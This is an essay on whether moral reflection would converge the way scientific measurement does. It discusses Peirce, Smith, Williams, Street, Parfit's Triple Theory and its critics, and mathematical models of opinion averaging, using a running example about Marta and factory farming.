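Charles Sanders Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), imagines nine investigators measuring the speed of light. One uses transits of Venus, another uses eclipses of Jupiter's moons, others use laboratory instruments, and several compare measurements of static and moving electricity. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves his method. Peirce holds that inquiry carries people "by a force outside of themselves to one and the same conclusion". He defines truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and reality as what that opinion represents.

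On Peirce's view, truth doesn't depend on what people happen to agree on. He allowed that human perversity could lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasted. The claim would still be false, because anyone who investigated for long enough, perhaps another species, would reject it. He described convergence as a hope that scientists share. Later theorems about reasoners who update on shared evidence support that hope only under strict conditions.

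Measurements of the speed of light show why the hope for convergence is reasonable. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau shone light through the gaps of a spinning wheel with 720 teeth, towards a mirror 8.63 km away. At 12.6 turns per second, the returning light hit the next tooth instead of passing through the gap. The wheel took 1/(12.6 × 1,440) of a second to move from gap to tooth. Light travelled 17.26 km in that time, so its speed was about 313,000 km per second. Léon Foucault got 298,000 with a rotating mirror in 1862. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had already obtained about 311,000 from electric charges and currents, without using a beam of light. The modern value is 299,792.

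These methods all measured the speed of light, but their errors were independent, like those of judges who form their opinions separately. A badly cut tooth on Fizeau's wheel could not have affected the result Foucault got with his mirror.

### From physics to ethics

The argument for moral convergence extends this pattern:

1. People who investigate the same scientific question from opposed starting points tend to reach the same answer if they continue long enough.
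2. They do so because they keep testing their beliefs against reasons and experience, and give up the beliefs that fail.
3. People can test moral beliefs against reasons and experience too.
4. So people who reflected on morality for long enough would also tend to reach the same answers.

Cheryl Misak defends the analogy in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000). In her version of Peirce's view, a true belief is one that no further inquiry would defeat. She thinks moral beliefs can be true in this sense because people revise them in response to experience, including the experience of others. Someone who thinks well of a local pig farm, for example, might change her mind after talking to a former worker. Misak thinks that inquirers must hope for an answer when they take up a moral question, but she doesn't promise that every question has one and expects them to be disappointed sometimes.

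Michael Smith made the stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral facts depend on convergence. On his account, something is desirable if people would want it once their desires were beyond reasoned criticism, which requires those desires to be informed, coherent and unified. Moral demands apply to people whatever they want, so every possible fully rational being must share the relevant desires. Even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that would be an accident, since other beings might have wanted something else.

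Smith expected rational agents' desires to converge because a coherent person's desires follow her beliefs about what is desirable, and those beliefs respond to argument. He thought that as religious thinking declined and people reasoned better, they would drop moral claims that no good argument supported. Sobel (1999) replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith had justified neither his claim that reasons for action require this convergence nor his confidence that it would happen.

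Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, agrees that the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon ends up believing that morality rests on principles people could justify to one another. To show that either has reasoned badly, Smith would have to say which premises deserve belief. He can't appeal to moral facts to do this, because he was relying on the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that such facts exist.

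In 1994 Smith blamed such failures on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define these faults without assuming the answer. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* criticizes his earlier reply to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare his victims. Smith's argument required all fully rational people to agree, so one such criminal would defeat it if he were fully rational. Derek Parfit later argued that several leading moral theories converge, but that convergence would still not include the criminal.

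Physicists also have to decide whose work to trust, but they can do it without assuming the answer they are looking for. For example, they don't need to know the speed of light to discover that a wheel used to measure it was turning more slowly than its operator thought.

### Williams on what explains agreement

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams accepted that people might one day agree about ethics, but he denied that their agreement would have the same explanation as agreement in science. When scientists converge, the best explanation may be that their answer represents how things are. Williams saw no hope of explaining agreement on general claims about right and wrong in this way.

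Suppose Marta and her neighbor both conclude, after years of thought, that factory farming is wrong. They may agree because it is wrong and each of them noticed, or because both grew up with dogs, read the same newspapers and can easily afford alternatives to meat. If the second explanation is complete, it accounts for their agreement without assuming that factory farming is wrong. By contrast, we can't explain why Fizeau and Foucault got similar measurements of the speed of light without mentioning how fast light travels.

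Williams based the contrast on what he called the absolute conception of the world, a description that investigators very unlike us could also reach. It would probably include mass and charge but not the color green. It should also help explain how creatures like us can discover it, and why grass looks green to us. Learning that explanation doesn't undermine our color judgments, because it shows that color vision reliably helps us find our way around the physical world. A similar account of moral concepts would show that they help people find their way around "some social world or other". Since there are many social worlds, a reflective person will still want to know which is best, and that is another ethical question.

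He also thought that ethics has no adequate theory of error, a general account of why people go wrong. Astronomers can explain why the sun seems to circle the earth. Shinger can explain why Shcanlon disagrees with him, for example by pointing to Shcanlon's upbringing or teachers, but Shcanlon can explain Shinger's views in the same way.

According to Williams, moral agreement is easiest to find where people reflect least. Members of a traditional society may agree about who is a coward or who has shown gratitude, and he counted this as knowledge. Once they ask whether these are good concepts to live by, they may lose confidence in them without finding general moral knowledge to replace them. He concluded that "in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge". If he is right, reflection could leave a society with more disagreement than before.

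Williams's objection removes one reason to expect moral convergence, but it isn't evidence of divergence. Common needs might lead all humans to the same endpoint even if there are no moral facts to discover. Williams considered a similar project, which would use facts about human nature to show which life is best for people, and found it intelligible but unlikely to succeed. Every society restrains killing and lying, but the restraints take very different forms, and human nature is probably compatible with many of them. An endpoint that did depend on human nature would also give beings with other needs no reason to adopt it.

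### Whether moral facts can explain moral beliefs

Moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, reply that moral facts often do explain moral beliefs, as Nicholas Sturgeon argued in 1985. In his example, people believe that Hitler was depraved because he was. If he hadn't been depraved, he would not have done what he did, and people would not believe that he was. In the same way, if factory farms treated pigs well, factory farming would not be wrong, and Marta would not believe that it was.

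A critic will answer that the pigs' suffering is the whole explanation. A realist like Sturgeon can reply that the wrongness consists of facts like the suffering, much as the temperature of a gas consists of the motion of its molecules. But someone who doesn't care about pigs could accept every fact about their suffering and still deny that it amounts to wrongness. Two sides in a similar dispute about temperature could settle it by making predictions and checking them with a thermometer.

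Hilary Putnam objected to the absolute conception itself. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, he points out that physicists can't define "supply" or "demand" in their own terms, although economists find laws that relate the two. Researchers in other fields can therefore discover real patterns that a perfected physics would leave out. Jane Heal, in *Ethics and the Absolute Conception*, also finds Williams's case against rational convergence unclear and incomplete. Putnam's point makes it harder to dismiss ethics for not being physics. But an economist who predicts that prices will fall can be proved wrong by her own standards, and Putnam's example doesn't provide a comparable test for ethics.

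### The ideally coherent Caligula

Sharon Street argues that flawless reasoning won't lead everyone to the same values, because what people conclude depends on what they valued at the start. She uses Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the facts, makes no errors of logic and has no buried sympathy that conflicts with his cruelty. Hearing about his victims' pain doesn't change his mind, because their pain is what he wants. His values are therefore stable under reflection, and on Street's view he has reason to torture people, although the rest of us have reason to stop him.

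If one such being is possible, then not all possible rational agents would converge. But he is much weaker evidence about human beings. Street herself stresses how unlike us he would have to be, and real people might all start within a single basin of attraction that excludes him.

Some strange values would also cause trouble for the person who holds them. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses one of Street's readings of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight. He happily schedules an agonizing operation for Tuesday, then regrets it when the day comes. A requirement that a person's preferences agree over time could rule out values like his, but it doesn't rule out Caligula's, because Caligula wants the same thing every day.

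In his newer argument, Smith also requires harmony between people. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A good parasite, for instance, is one that lives successfully off its host. Agents are beings that act on their beliefs to satisfy their desires, and Smith ranks them by how robustly they do what they have reason to do. An agent's own later desires can interfere with this, and so can other agents. Smith concludes that the best agents would live among others like themselves, and that all of them would want everyone to have the abilities that agency requires and want not to interfere with one another. On this view, Caligula is a defective agent, however coherent he is, because he lacks these two desires.

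This convergence is much narrower than the one Smith defended in 1994. Beyond the two shared desires, ideal agents may want anything. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), Smith derives two moral principles that people must weigh against each other, one resembling a strict duty and the other a goal to promote. In his 2024 paper he accepts that the weights are vague and expects people to settle them partly by agreeing on social rules. He counts kangaroos and sharks as agents, so pigs presumably qualify. But Marta would still not know how heavily to weigh the pigs' interests against her wish to eat pork.

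Caligula can answer that he doesn't aim to be a good specimen of an agent, just as a person who learned that she made a poor parasite would not try to become a better one. He can also make himself too powerful for anyone to obstruct. Smith calls such success fragile, since Caligula might easily have been weaker. But this shows only that Caligula would benefit if other people wanted not to interfere with him, not that he would benefit from wanting not to interfere with them. Smith also does not yet argue that his account of the ideal agent is the best one, leaving that for another occasion.

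Other realists can accept that Caligula might never change his mind. Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* sets out a challenge that Street poses to realists: if natural causes shaped our moral intuitions and moral facts had no influence on those causes, it would be a "striking coincidence" for the intuitions to be anywhere near correct. Chappell thinks realists should deny that moral knowledge needs the kind of support the skeptic demands. They can then say that Caligula started in the wrong place. Sarah McGrath has likewise argued that there could be moral facts on which ideal reasoners would not converge. Realists who reply in these ways may save moral truth, but they give up the idea that reflection would lead everyone to it.

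### Whether scientists would always agree

The argument also assumes that scientists would agree in the end, but convergence in science has been less orderly than Peirce's example suggests. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light and settled on 299,776 km per second, give or take 4. This was 16 too low, four times his stated error, even though physicists of the time largely agreed with one another. A few years later, Louis Essen got about 299,792 by a new method using microwaves in a metal cavity. The consensus changed because the new method did not share the faults of the old ones.

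Theories are harder to check than numbers. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, and that these particles explain heredity. Stanford finds that Darwin and his successors repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well, including some that biologists later accepted. He infers that scientists today are probably overlooking alternatives too. Moral philosophers have at least as much reason to worry, since they also argue by eliminating rivals.

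Ian Hacking began a related debate in 1999 by asking whether a successful science could have turned out differently. Andrew Pickering had argued that physicists could have built an equally successful physics without quarks, while Steven Weinberg expected that intelligent aliens would have found the same laws of physics as we have. Hacking's view was roughly that history determines which questions scientists ask, but not the answers once the questions have a clear meaning.

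In 1994, James Cushing argued in detail that physicists might have adopted David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics if events had gone slightly differently. In Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions, yet it makes the same predictions as the standard version. Louis de Broglie had presented an early form of it in 1927. Nobody can rerun the history of physics to check, but if Cushing was right, two scientific communities could agree on every measurement and hold different theories about what the world is like.

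The case for convergence in science is strongest for measurements and predictions, and weaker for theories about what lies behind them. Shinger and Shcanlon disagree about theory, and they have no shared moral measurements to rely on, because each may reject the other's judgments about particular cases.

### What could correct moral mistakes

A small model shows what measurement contributes. Suppose an inquirer's own standards favor the view s, while the world returns the value T whenever she measures it. At each step she moves a fraction m of the way towards s and a fraction k of the way towards T:

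xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + m(s − xₙ) + k(T − xₙ)

She settles at (ms + kT)/(m + k). Two inquirers whose standards favor +1 and −1 therefore end up 2m/(m + k) apart. With m = 0.1 and k = 0.4, the distance is 0.4. If better instruments change m to 0.01 and k to 0.49, the distance falls to 0.04. If k is zero, they end up 2 apart, like the two versions of Marta who corrected themselves by opposite standards.

The result assumes that T is the same for both inquirers and that neither can choose it. Facts about the world meet these conditions, and many moral views depend on such facts. Marta's argument from pain assumes that pigs suffer about as much as dogs, and researchers can look for evidence of this, for instance by testing whether injured pigs will work for painkillers. But Caligula already knows every fact of this kind, and no such experiment could show whether a decent life makes up for an early death.

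Moral experience, which matters most to Misak, is a less reliable guide. Marta can't choose how she will feel in a slaughterhouse, and her horror may overturn a principle she was sure of. A man who has worked there for a year may feel nothing. He may have got used to something terrible, or got over a squeamishness that had no bearing on right and wrong. Physicists who suspect a thermometer has drifted can check it against one that works differently, but it isn't clear what Marta and the worker could check their feelings against.

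Consistency is the test philosophers use most. Peirce observed that facts rarely change the mind of a philosopher who follows what he called the a priori method, but that such a person will often retract an opinion that conflicts with something he has said elsewhere. Peirce thought this was a poor substitute for investigation, because the method is one "which would lead another man to a different result". The search for reflective equilibrium relies heavily on the same test, so it can remove many contradictions while k stays close to zero.

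Societies also try out moral rules and live with the consequences. If a rule makes people miserable, they may protest, leave or revolt, even if those in charge believe the rule is fair. This outside pressure may explain some moral changes, but its strength depends on how much power the people who suffer have, as well as on how badly they are treated. A rule that is terrible for pigs could last indefinitely, because pigs don't revolt.

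If inquiry converges because of outside feedback, moral disagreements should narrow most where they depend on something people can measure. Two people might agree within a few years on how much a pig suffers, yet disagree for the rest of their lives about whether a short, pleasant life benefits the pig.

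## Parfit's claim that three moral theories converge

Moral disagreements can outlast agreement on the facts because people hold different moral theories. Derek Parfit thought that the main theories disagree much less than their supporters believe. He worked on three of them:

- Kantian ethics, which comes from Immanuel Kant, tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to act on.
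- Contractualism tells people to follow principles that they could justify to one another.
- Consequentialism judges conduct by how good the results are. Act consequentialists apply this to each act separately. Rule consequentialists look for the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, then judge acts by those rules.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit concluded that supporters of the three theories are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". This mattered to him because he thought deep disagreement about the nature of morality was among the strongest reasons to doubt that there are moral truths (quoted in Chappell 2021, *Parfit's Ethics*). If people hold conflicting theories, and none of them has reason to think she is the one who is right, perhaps nobody is. Agreement would remove some of that doubt, as it does in science. It might also mean that Marta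 would reach the same principles whether she started as a Kantian or a consequentialist.

### From Kant's formula to the Triple Theory

Kant held that it is wrong to act on a maxim, roughly the policy behind an act, that you could not will to be a universal law. Parfit revised this test and then argued that it leads to the other two theories:

1. Stop judging the policy behind the act. Someone who gives more to charity than the average person follows a policy that not everyone could follow, but she does nothing wrong. Parfit asks instead whether we could rationally will that everyone believe such acts to be permissible. This is a change to Kant.
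2. Ask what everyone could will, and not only the person acting. A man who can save his life only by murdering someone might rationally will that everyone think such murders permissible, since otherwise he dies. His victim could not. The formula becomes "follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will". This changes Kant again.
3. Add an account of reasons. An informed person can rationally will whatever she has sufficient reason to choose. She has reasons to favor herself and the people she loves, and also impartial reasons to care about everyone. When these conflict, she often has sufficient reason to go either way.
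4. Everyone could rationally will the "optimific" principles, Parfit's name for those whose universal acceptance would make things go best from an impartial point of view.
5. Nobody else's favorite principles pass the same test. Any very different set would be much worse for some people, who would have both personal and impartial reasons not to choose it.
6. So the revised Kantian formula tells everyone to follow the optimific principles, which is what rule consequentialists believe. Consequentialism takes part in the agreement only in this form, which judges acts by rules.
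7. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism says that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid it. For each alternative to the optimific principles, someone has an objection so strong that she could not rationally choose it. Nobody has so strong an objection to the optimific ones, so nobody could reasonably reject them. For this to work, Scanlon has to let people add up their objections, which he had ruled out.
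8. The result is the Triple Theory. An act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that is "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable".

Parfit's 2002 lectures, published as *What We Could Rationally Will* (2004), contain an early version of steps 2 to 6. In them, Parfit contrasts his test with Rawls's, in which imaginary choosers don't know who they are. Rawls's choosers are bound to agree, because they know nothing that could lead them to disagree. Parfit compares this to a frontal lobotomy. In his own test, each person knows who she is and imagines that she alone can choose the principles everyone will accept. Nothing guarantees that everyone could rationally choose the same principles, so it would be significant if they could.

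### Marta and the antidote

Suppose Marta and five strangers have swallowed the same poison. She has enough antidote to save either herself or all five strangers, each of whom needs a fifth as much as she does. One principle requires saving the larger number, and another allows whoever holds the antidote to keep it. Suppose also that things would go best if everyone accepted the first principle.

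| Who is choosing | "Save the larger number" | "The holder may keep it" |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | Worse for her, better impartially, so she could rationally choose it | Better for her, worse impartially, so she could rationally choose it |
| Each stranger | Better in both ways, so he could rationally choose it | Worse in both ways, so he could not rationally choose it |

Only the first principle is one that all six could rationally choose. This depends entirely on Parfit's account of reasons. If people had reason to care only about themselves, Marta could rationally choose only the second principle and the strangers only the first, so there would be no principle that all six could choose. If reasons came from desires, the answer would depend on what each person wanted, and the coherent Caligula would block any principle that spared his victims. Parfit needs Marta's reasons to live to be strong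 enough that she may keep the antidote, but not so strong that giving it up would be irrational.

Parfit believes that a person has sufficient reason to die if this would save two strangers, but he knows that many people will disagree, so he offers an argument that assumes much less. In his example, a rich woman gives a stranger's well-being only a millionth of the weight she gives her own. If she gave up $10,000, the world's poorest people would receive a trillion dollars. They would gain at least a hundred million times what she lost, so even by her own weighting, their gain would count for at least a hundred times as much as her loss. Parfit thinks that choosing principles is similar, because they would apply to everyone now and in the future. Even someone who would die young under the optimific principles could rationally choose them if those principles saved several million other people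 from dying young.

The multiplication fails for someone who gives strangers no weight. Parfit answers that she has reason to care about them even if she doesn't, so he has to reject every theory that bases reasons on desires. The multiplication also fails if few lives are at stake. Suppose Marta and the five strangers are the last people alive. If she gives each of them a millionth of the weight she gives herself, the five together count for far less than she does. Chappell finds it odd that whether you may sacrifice your child to save five others should depend on whether unrelated future generations will exist. A parent might also deny that she could ever rationally sacrifice her child, however many people it saved.

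### What Kantians thought was missing

Susan Wolf and Barbara Herman, who wrote commentaries for *On What Matters*, thought that Parfit had left out much of what makes Kant's ethics distinctive. Wolf objected that he had abandoned respect for autonomy, which often forbids treating people in ways they don't actually agree to. Marta could rationally agree to give up the antidote, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it from her. Parfit (2017) replied in *Responses* that many acts are wrong because the person affected did not consent, and that people may have rights against being treated in certain ways without their actual consent. So he didn't ignore consent, but if such rights hold only because things go better when everyone accepts them, a Kantian will say that they rest on the wrong foundation.

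Herman argued that Parfit's method doesn't suit Kant's theory, in which an act is wrong because of a fault in the reasoning behind it. Parfit's main reason for dropping maxims is the case of an egoist who saves a drowning child, hoping for a reward. The man's policy is bad and his act deserves no moral credit, but saving the child isn't wrong. Parfit compares his revisions to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew.

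Other critics doubt that Parfit's Kantianism is faithful to Kant. Morgan (2009), in *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?*, argues that no genuinely Kantian theory could lead to consequentialism. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, say the central idea of Kantian ethics is that all reasons for action depend on what a rational will requires. Parfit, they argue, starts with reasons that don't depend on this and uses them to work out what people could will. They conclude that even if his Kantianism agrees with the other two theories, this doesn't show that Kant's would.

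I think the egoist is a good reason to revise Kant's formula, and a revised formula can be true even if Kant would have rejected it. But if the revised formula is no longer Kantian, Parfit has not shown that Kantians converge with defenders of the other two theories.

Wolf also suggested that ethics may have no single peak, only a mountain range that goes on indefinitely. Kitcher, in *The Lure of the Peak*, found this suggestion cogent and Parfit's reply much too brief.

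### Scanlon's theory without its restriction

Scanlon originally allowed people to reject a principle only because of what it would do to some individual. Suppose doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or give each of a thousand others five more years. If each person's complaint is weighed separately, the person who would lose twenty years has the strongest one, so the doctors should help her. Parfit thinks this is clearly wrong, because the thousand would together lose 5,000 years.

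Parfit also wants people to be able to object on impersonal grounds. Suppose a country's energy policy will lower the quality of life in later centuries but also change who is born. The people living then will have no complaint on their own behalf, since they would never have existed under a different policy. He thinks the policy can still be wrong.

These may be improvements, but the first one removes much of what separates Scanlon's theory from consequentialism. Many contractualists reject adding up different people's benefits because they want to protect individuals from large numbers of people who would each gain a little. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, points out that Scanlon must give up this restriction for his theory to agree with the other two. Parfit replies that he is defending the widely accepted belief that it matters how many people benefit,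 and that Scanlon is the one who gave up something valuable.

Scanlon called his commentary "How I Am Not a Kantian". Marta's case shows why the two tests might give different answers. She could rationally accept a principle that requires her to give up the antidote, but a person can have enough reason to accept a sacrifice and also enough reason to refuse it. Parfit answers that the strangers have a stronger objection to the other principle than she has to this one. But each stranger, like Marta, would lose one life, so their objection is stronger only if the number of people counts. Scanlon had his own argument for letting numbers break ties like this one, but it doesn't support the claim of the thousand patients, whose individual losses are smaller.

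### The step to the best consequences

Other critics accepted the Kantian formula for the sake of argument but denied that it leads to consequentialism. In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) argues that people may have decisive reasons to choose principles that prohibit harming others.

One of Parfit's examples compares two principles about destroying one person's leg to save another's life. The first forbids seriously injuring someone as a means of helping others, and the second permits this if it prevents a much greater burden. Many people prefer the first because they think using someone in this way is wrong. Parfit says they can't appeal to this belief when they apply the formula, because the formula is supposed to determine what is wrong. If they compare only the losses, the formula supports the second principle, because losing a life is worse than losing a leg.

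Otsuka agrees that they can't appeal to wrongness. But he thinks their sense of wrongness may have alerted them to something else that matters, namely that someone is using another person's body as a tool. They can then cite that fact directly. Parfit tests such claims by asking whether a feature would still matter if the act were permissible. If artificial contraception turned out not to be wrong, few people who think it is wrong would see any strong reason to avoid it just because it is artificial. Being used as a tool seems different to me, because someone might object to it strongly even if she thought it was justified.

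Otsuka also sees a problem with the word "best". Some opponents of consequentialism think everyone has impartial reason to want innocent people not to be killed as a means, whatever else is at stake. On their view, the optimific principles would forbid such killing absolutely, and Kantian rule consequentialism would be consequentialist only in name. Parfit could then still claim that the theories agree, but people who accepted this claim might disagree about whether to sacrifice the leg.

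Michael Ridge, also writing in 2009, argued that Parfit had chosen the wrong version of rule consequentialism, because a plausible version has to consider what would happen at every level of acceptance, not only if everyone accepted the rules. Parfit's own example, the rule "follow the best rules unless someone else has broken them, in which case do whatever you like", shows why. Things would go perfectly well if everyone followed this rule, but in the real world someone has always broken the rules, so it permits anything.

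Parfit answers this objection by arguing that rule consequentialists should judge rules by what would happen if different numbers of people followed them. This solves the problem for rule consequentialists, but the Kantian formula is still about universal acceptance. If only one of the two theories changes, they may no longer lead to the same principles.

### Volume three

The third volume of *On What Matters* came out in January 2017, the week Parfit died. In it he tried to extend the agreement to more of his opponents. Hooker had argued that it should also include common-sense morality, with its duties to keep promises, avoid harming people and look after one's family, which would turn the Triple Theory into a Quadruple Theory. Parfit in effect accepted this. Hooker would consider adding a version of virtue ethics as a fifth.

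Parfit also developed a form of act consequentialism in which breaking a promise or deceiving someone is bad in itself. Its verdicts are closer to common sense, but he still found rule consequentialism more plausible, partly because it better explains why people should not pollute when each person's contribution does imperceptible harm. Chappell thinks Parfit had already answered this objection to act consequentialism in 1984, when he argued that tiny harms to enough people can add up to a serious wrong.

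In the same volume, Parfit discussed what moral claims are with Peter Railton, a naturalist who thinks moral facts are a kind of natural fact, and Allan Gibbard, an expressivist who explains moral claims by the attitudes they express. According to the review of *On What Matters, Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Parfit had thought in the second volume that both views must be fundamentally mistaken, because otherwise nothing would matter. Railton and Gibbard each suggested that a suitably developed version of his own view could be combined with Parfit's, and Parfit came to agree.

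Parfit's agreement with Railton and Gibbard is better evidence about reflection than the Triple Theory, because three people who had defended opposed views for decades ended up closer together. But they were reading and answering one another, and some of the change came from clearing up misunderstandings. In a similar exchange with David Copp, another naturalist, Parfit wrote that he was glad to learn Copp's view was not the near-nihilism he had been attacking. The agreement also concerns what kind of truths moral truths are, and people who share it could still disagree about whether Marta should keep the antidote.

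### One philosopher and three theories

The Triple Theory was mostly Parfit's work. He reworked all three theories himself, using his own judgment about which objections were serious, whereas Fizeau and Foucault built their instruments separately. McNaughton and Rawling remark that theories will of course agree if someone has modified them to do so.

The more freely each theory can be modified, the more likely the three are to agree by chance. Suppose each tradition has ten defensible versions, and each version supports one of a hundred possible moral codes at random. The chance that all three traditions have a version supporting the same code is about 8%. With fifty versions each, it is more than 99%. Parfit didn't search at random, and he had independent reasons for many of his changes, such as the cases of the egoist and the thousand patients. So the agreement is some evidence that the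 theories converge, but much weaker evidence than if Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists had each improved their own theory and then compared results.

Even that comparison might not show much. Hooker finds the agreement unsurprising because Parfit relied on reflective equilibrium, which favors the versions of each theory that fit our moral intuitions. If philosophers adjust three theories to fit the same intuitions, they will end up with similar theories, however different the originals were. The convergence would then come from the intuitions, and people who started with different intuitions could end up with a different triple theory.

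Parfit also argues only that everyone could rationally choose the optimific principles, and he doesn't predict that they would. He says that a person who would die young under these principles might just as rationally choose the ones that are best for her and the people she loves. Two versions of Marta could therefore reason perfectly by his standards and choose different principles. So his argument gives no reason to think that everyone's reflection will move towards the optimific principles.

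The agreement also leaves out the many consequentialists who are act consequentialists. Parfit uses his Kantian formula to argue against their theory, since things would probably go worse if everyone accepted it. They can reply that a theory may be true even if it would be better for people not to believe it, as Parfit had argued in 1984. Chappell notes that Parfit never explicitly rejected the idea behind their view, that all that ultimately matters is how well things go. In letters, Parfit still treated act consequentialism as defensible.

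In the 2017 *Responses*, Parfit says he was not trying to defend or even state an ultimate moral view. He thought there were strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, but that people could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with their intuitions. He also left open which restrictions on harming people the theory would support.

Parfit's critics mostly kept their own views. Wolf, Herman and Scanlon did not adopt the Triple Theory, and Herman continued to develop her own Kantian account, as in *Duty and Deontology*. Hooker accepts much of the conclusion, but he was already defending rule consequentialism in the 1990s, long before *On What Matters* appeared. Chappell, writing ten years after the book, doubts that seeking convergence is a good project and would prefer that philosophers develop the principles they find most plausible. Parfit's own views changed more than his critics'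 did. Act consequentialism was the dominant moral theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), had only a minor place in the first two volumes of *On What Matters*, and received more attention than any other moral theory in the third, where he finally argued that rule consequentialism was better.

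## Mathematical models of groups that exchange opinions

Parfit, Railton and Gibbard came closer to agreement after years of reading and answering one another. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists have studied this kind of process with simple models, in which each member of a group has an opinion and changes it by a fixed rule after learning what the others think. Agreement is common in these models, but how much it depends on people's starting opinions varies greatly with the rule.

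### Repeated averaging

Morris DeGroot proposed the standard model in 1974. An opinion is a number, and in each round everyone replaces theirs with a weighted average of the whole group's opinions. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner gave the model a philosophical defense in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), where the weights express how much people respect one another's judgment. The rule for person i is

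xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose each person's opinion is a number for how much a pig's suffering matters compared with the same amount of human suffering. Marta starts at 1 and her neighbor starts at 0. He gives his own opinion a weight of 0.6 and hers a weight of 0.4. She gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and his a weight of 0.2.

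| Round | Neighbor | Marta | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.688 | 0.064 |

The gap shrinks to 40% of its size each round, and both opinions approach 2/3. They have to meet there because his opinion plus twice hers, divided by three, stays the same in every round. If he had started at d instead of 0, the consensus would have been d/3 higher. The two are therefore certain to agree, but their starting opinions determine what they agree on.

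Every number is a possible endpoint in this model, so it doesn't fit any of the pictures with one basin or a few. A small difference at the start shrinks to a fixed fraction of its size and then persists. In a group of a thousand people with equal influence, a chance change in one person's starting opinion moves the consensus by a thousandth of that change, but an event that shifts everyone's starting opinion by the same amount, such as a book they all read first, moves the consensus by the full amount.

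The consensus can also keep drifting, even while the group stays close to agreement. If random events move Marta's opinion up or down by 0.01 each round, the two stay close together, but nothing pulls their shared view back to where it was. After 10,000 rounds it will typically have moved by about 0.67.

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, state that a group reaches consensus from any starting opinions if and only if, after enough rounds, any two members give some weight, directly or through others, to at least one person in common. Two people who start at 0 and 1 and adopt each other's latest opinion every round fail this condition and swap opinions forever. A village split into two circles that ignore each other also fails it, and ends with one view per circle. Lehrer, in *Consensus in art and science*, also makes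 convergence depend on how the members of a community are connected.

People may also listen less as time goes on. In an example from Hegselmann and Krause, one person never changes her mind, while the other gives her opinion a weight of 1/t in round t, starting from round 2. His opinion still converges to hers, but slowly, with 1% of the gap left after round 100. If the weight falls as 1/t² instead, his opinion converges only to the midpoint between their starting opinions. So persistent disagreement may show only that people became set in their views too quickly.

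Lehrer and Wagner thought that rational people should average, since refusing amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. But Marta could take her neighbor's opinion into account once and then stop. In later rounds he has no new evidence about pigs, only a new number that already reflects her opinion. Stubborn people also get more influence under this rule. If Marta learns nothing new but lowers the weight she gives her neighbor from 0.2 to 0.05, the consensus rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

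Repeated averaging makes more sense for friends choosing a restaurant, who each want the others to be happy and may keep adjusting their preferences until everyone is. Some moral disagreements may be like this, but the result would be a compromise that people came to prefer. The model also needs a common scale, and there is no midpoint between "never use an animal as a mere means" and "giving a creature a good life does it a favor". It also needs a reason for the weights. Track records can provide one for forecasters, but deciding whom to trust about pigs may already require a view about pigs.

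Laboratory evidence suggests that many people do something like averaging. Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri (2020) put Indian villagers and Mexican university students into networks of seven. Each participant got a private clue about which of two states was true, then guessed repeatedly while seeing some of the others' guesses. They estimated that about 10% of the villagers and half of the students reasoned in a more sophisticated, Bayesian way, and that the rest followed a rule like DeGroot's. The question had a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether people also average their values.

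### Staying attached to a first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed DeGroot's rule so that people never entirely let go of their first opinions. Person i gives a fixed weight gᵢ to the opinion he started with and averages as before with the rest:

xᵢ(t + 1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

If Marta and her neighbor both have g = 0.2 and keep their earlier weights, he settles at 0.47 and she at 0.76, so they still disagree when their opinions stop changing. Hegselmann and Krause repeat a larger example from Friedkin and Johnsen, in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person listens to nobody, so with the same weights and no anchors, all four would end at 75.

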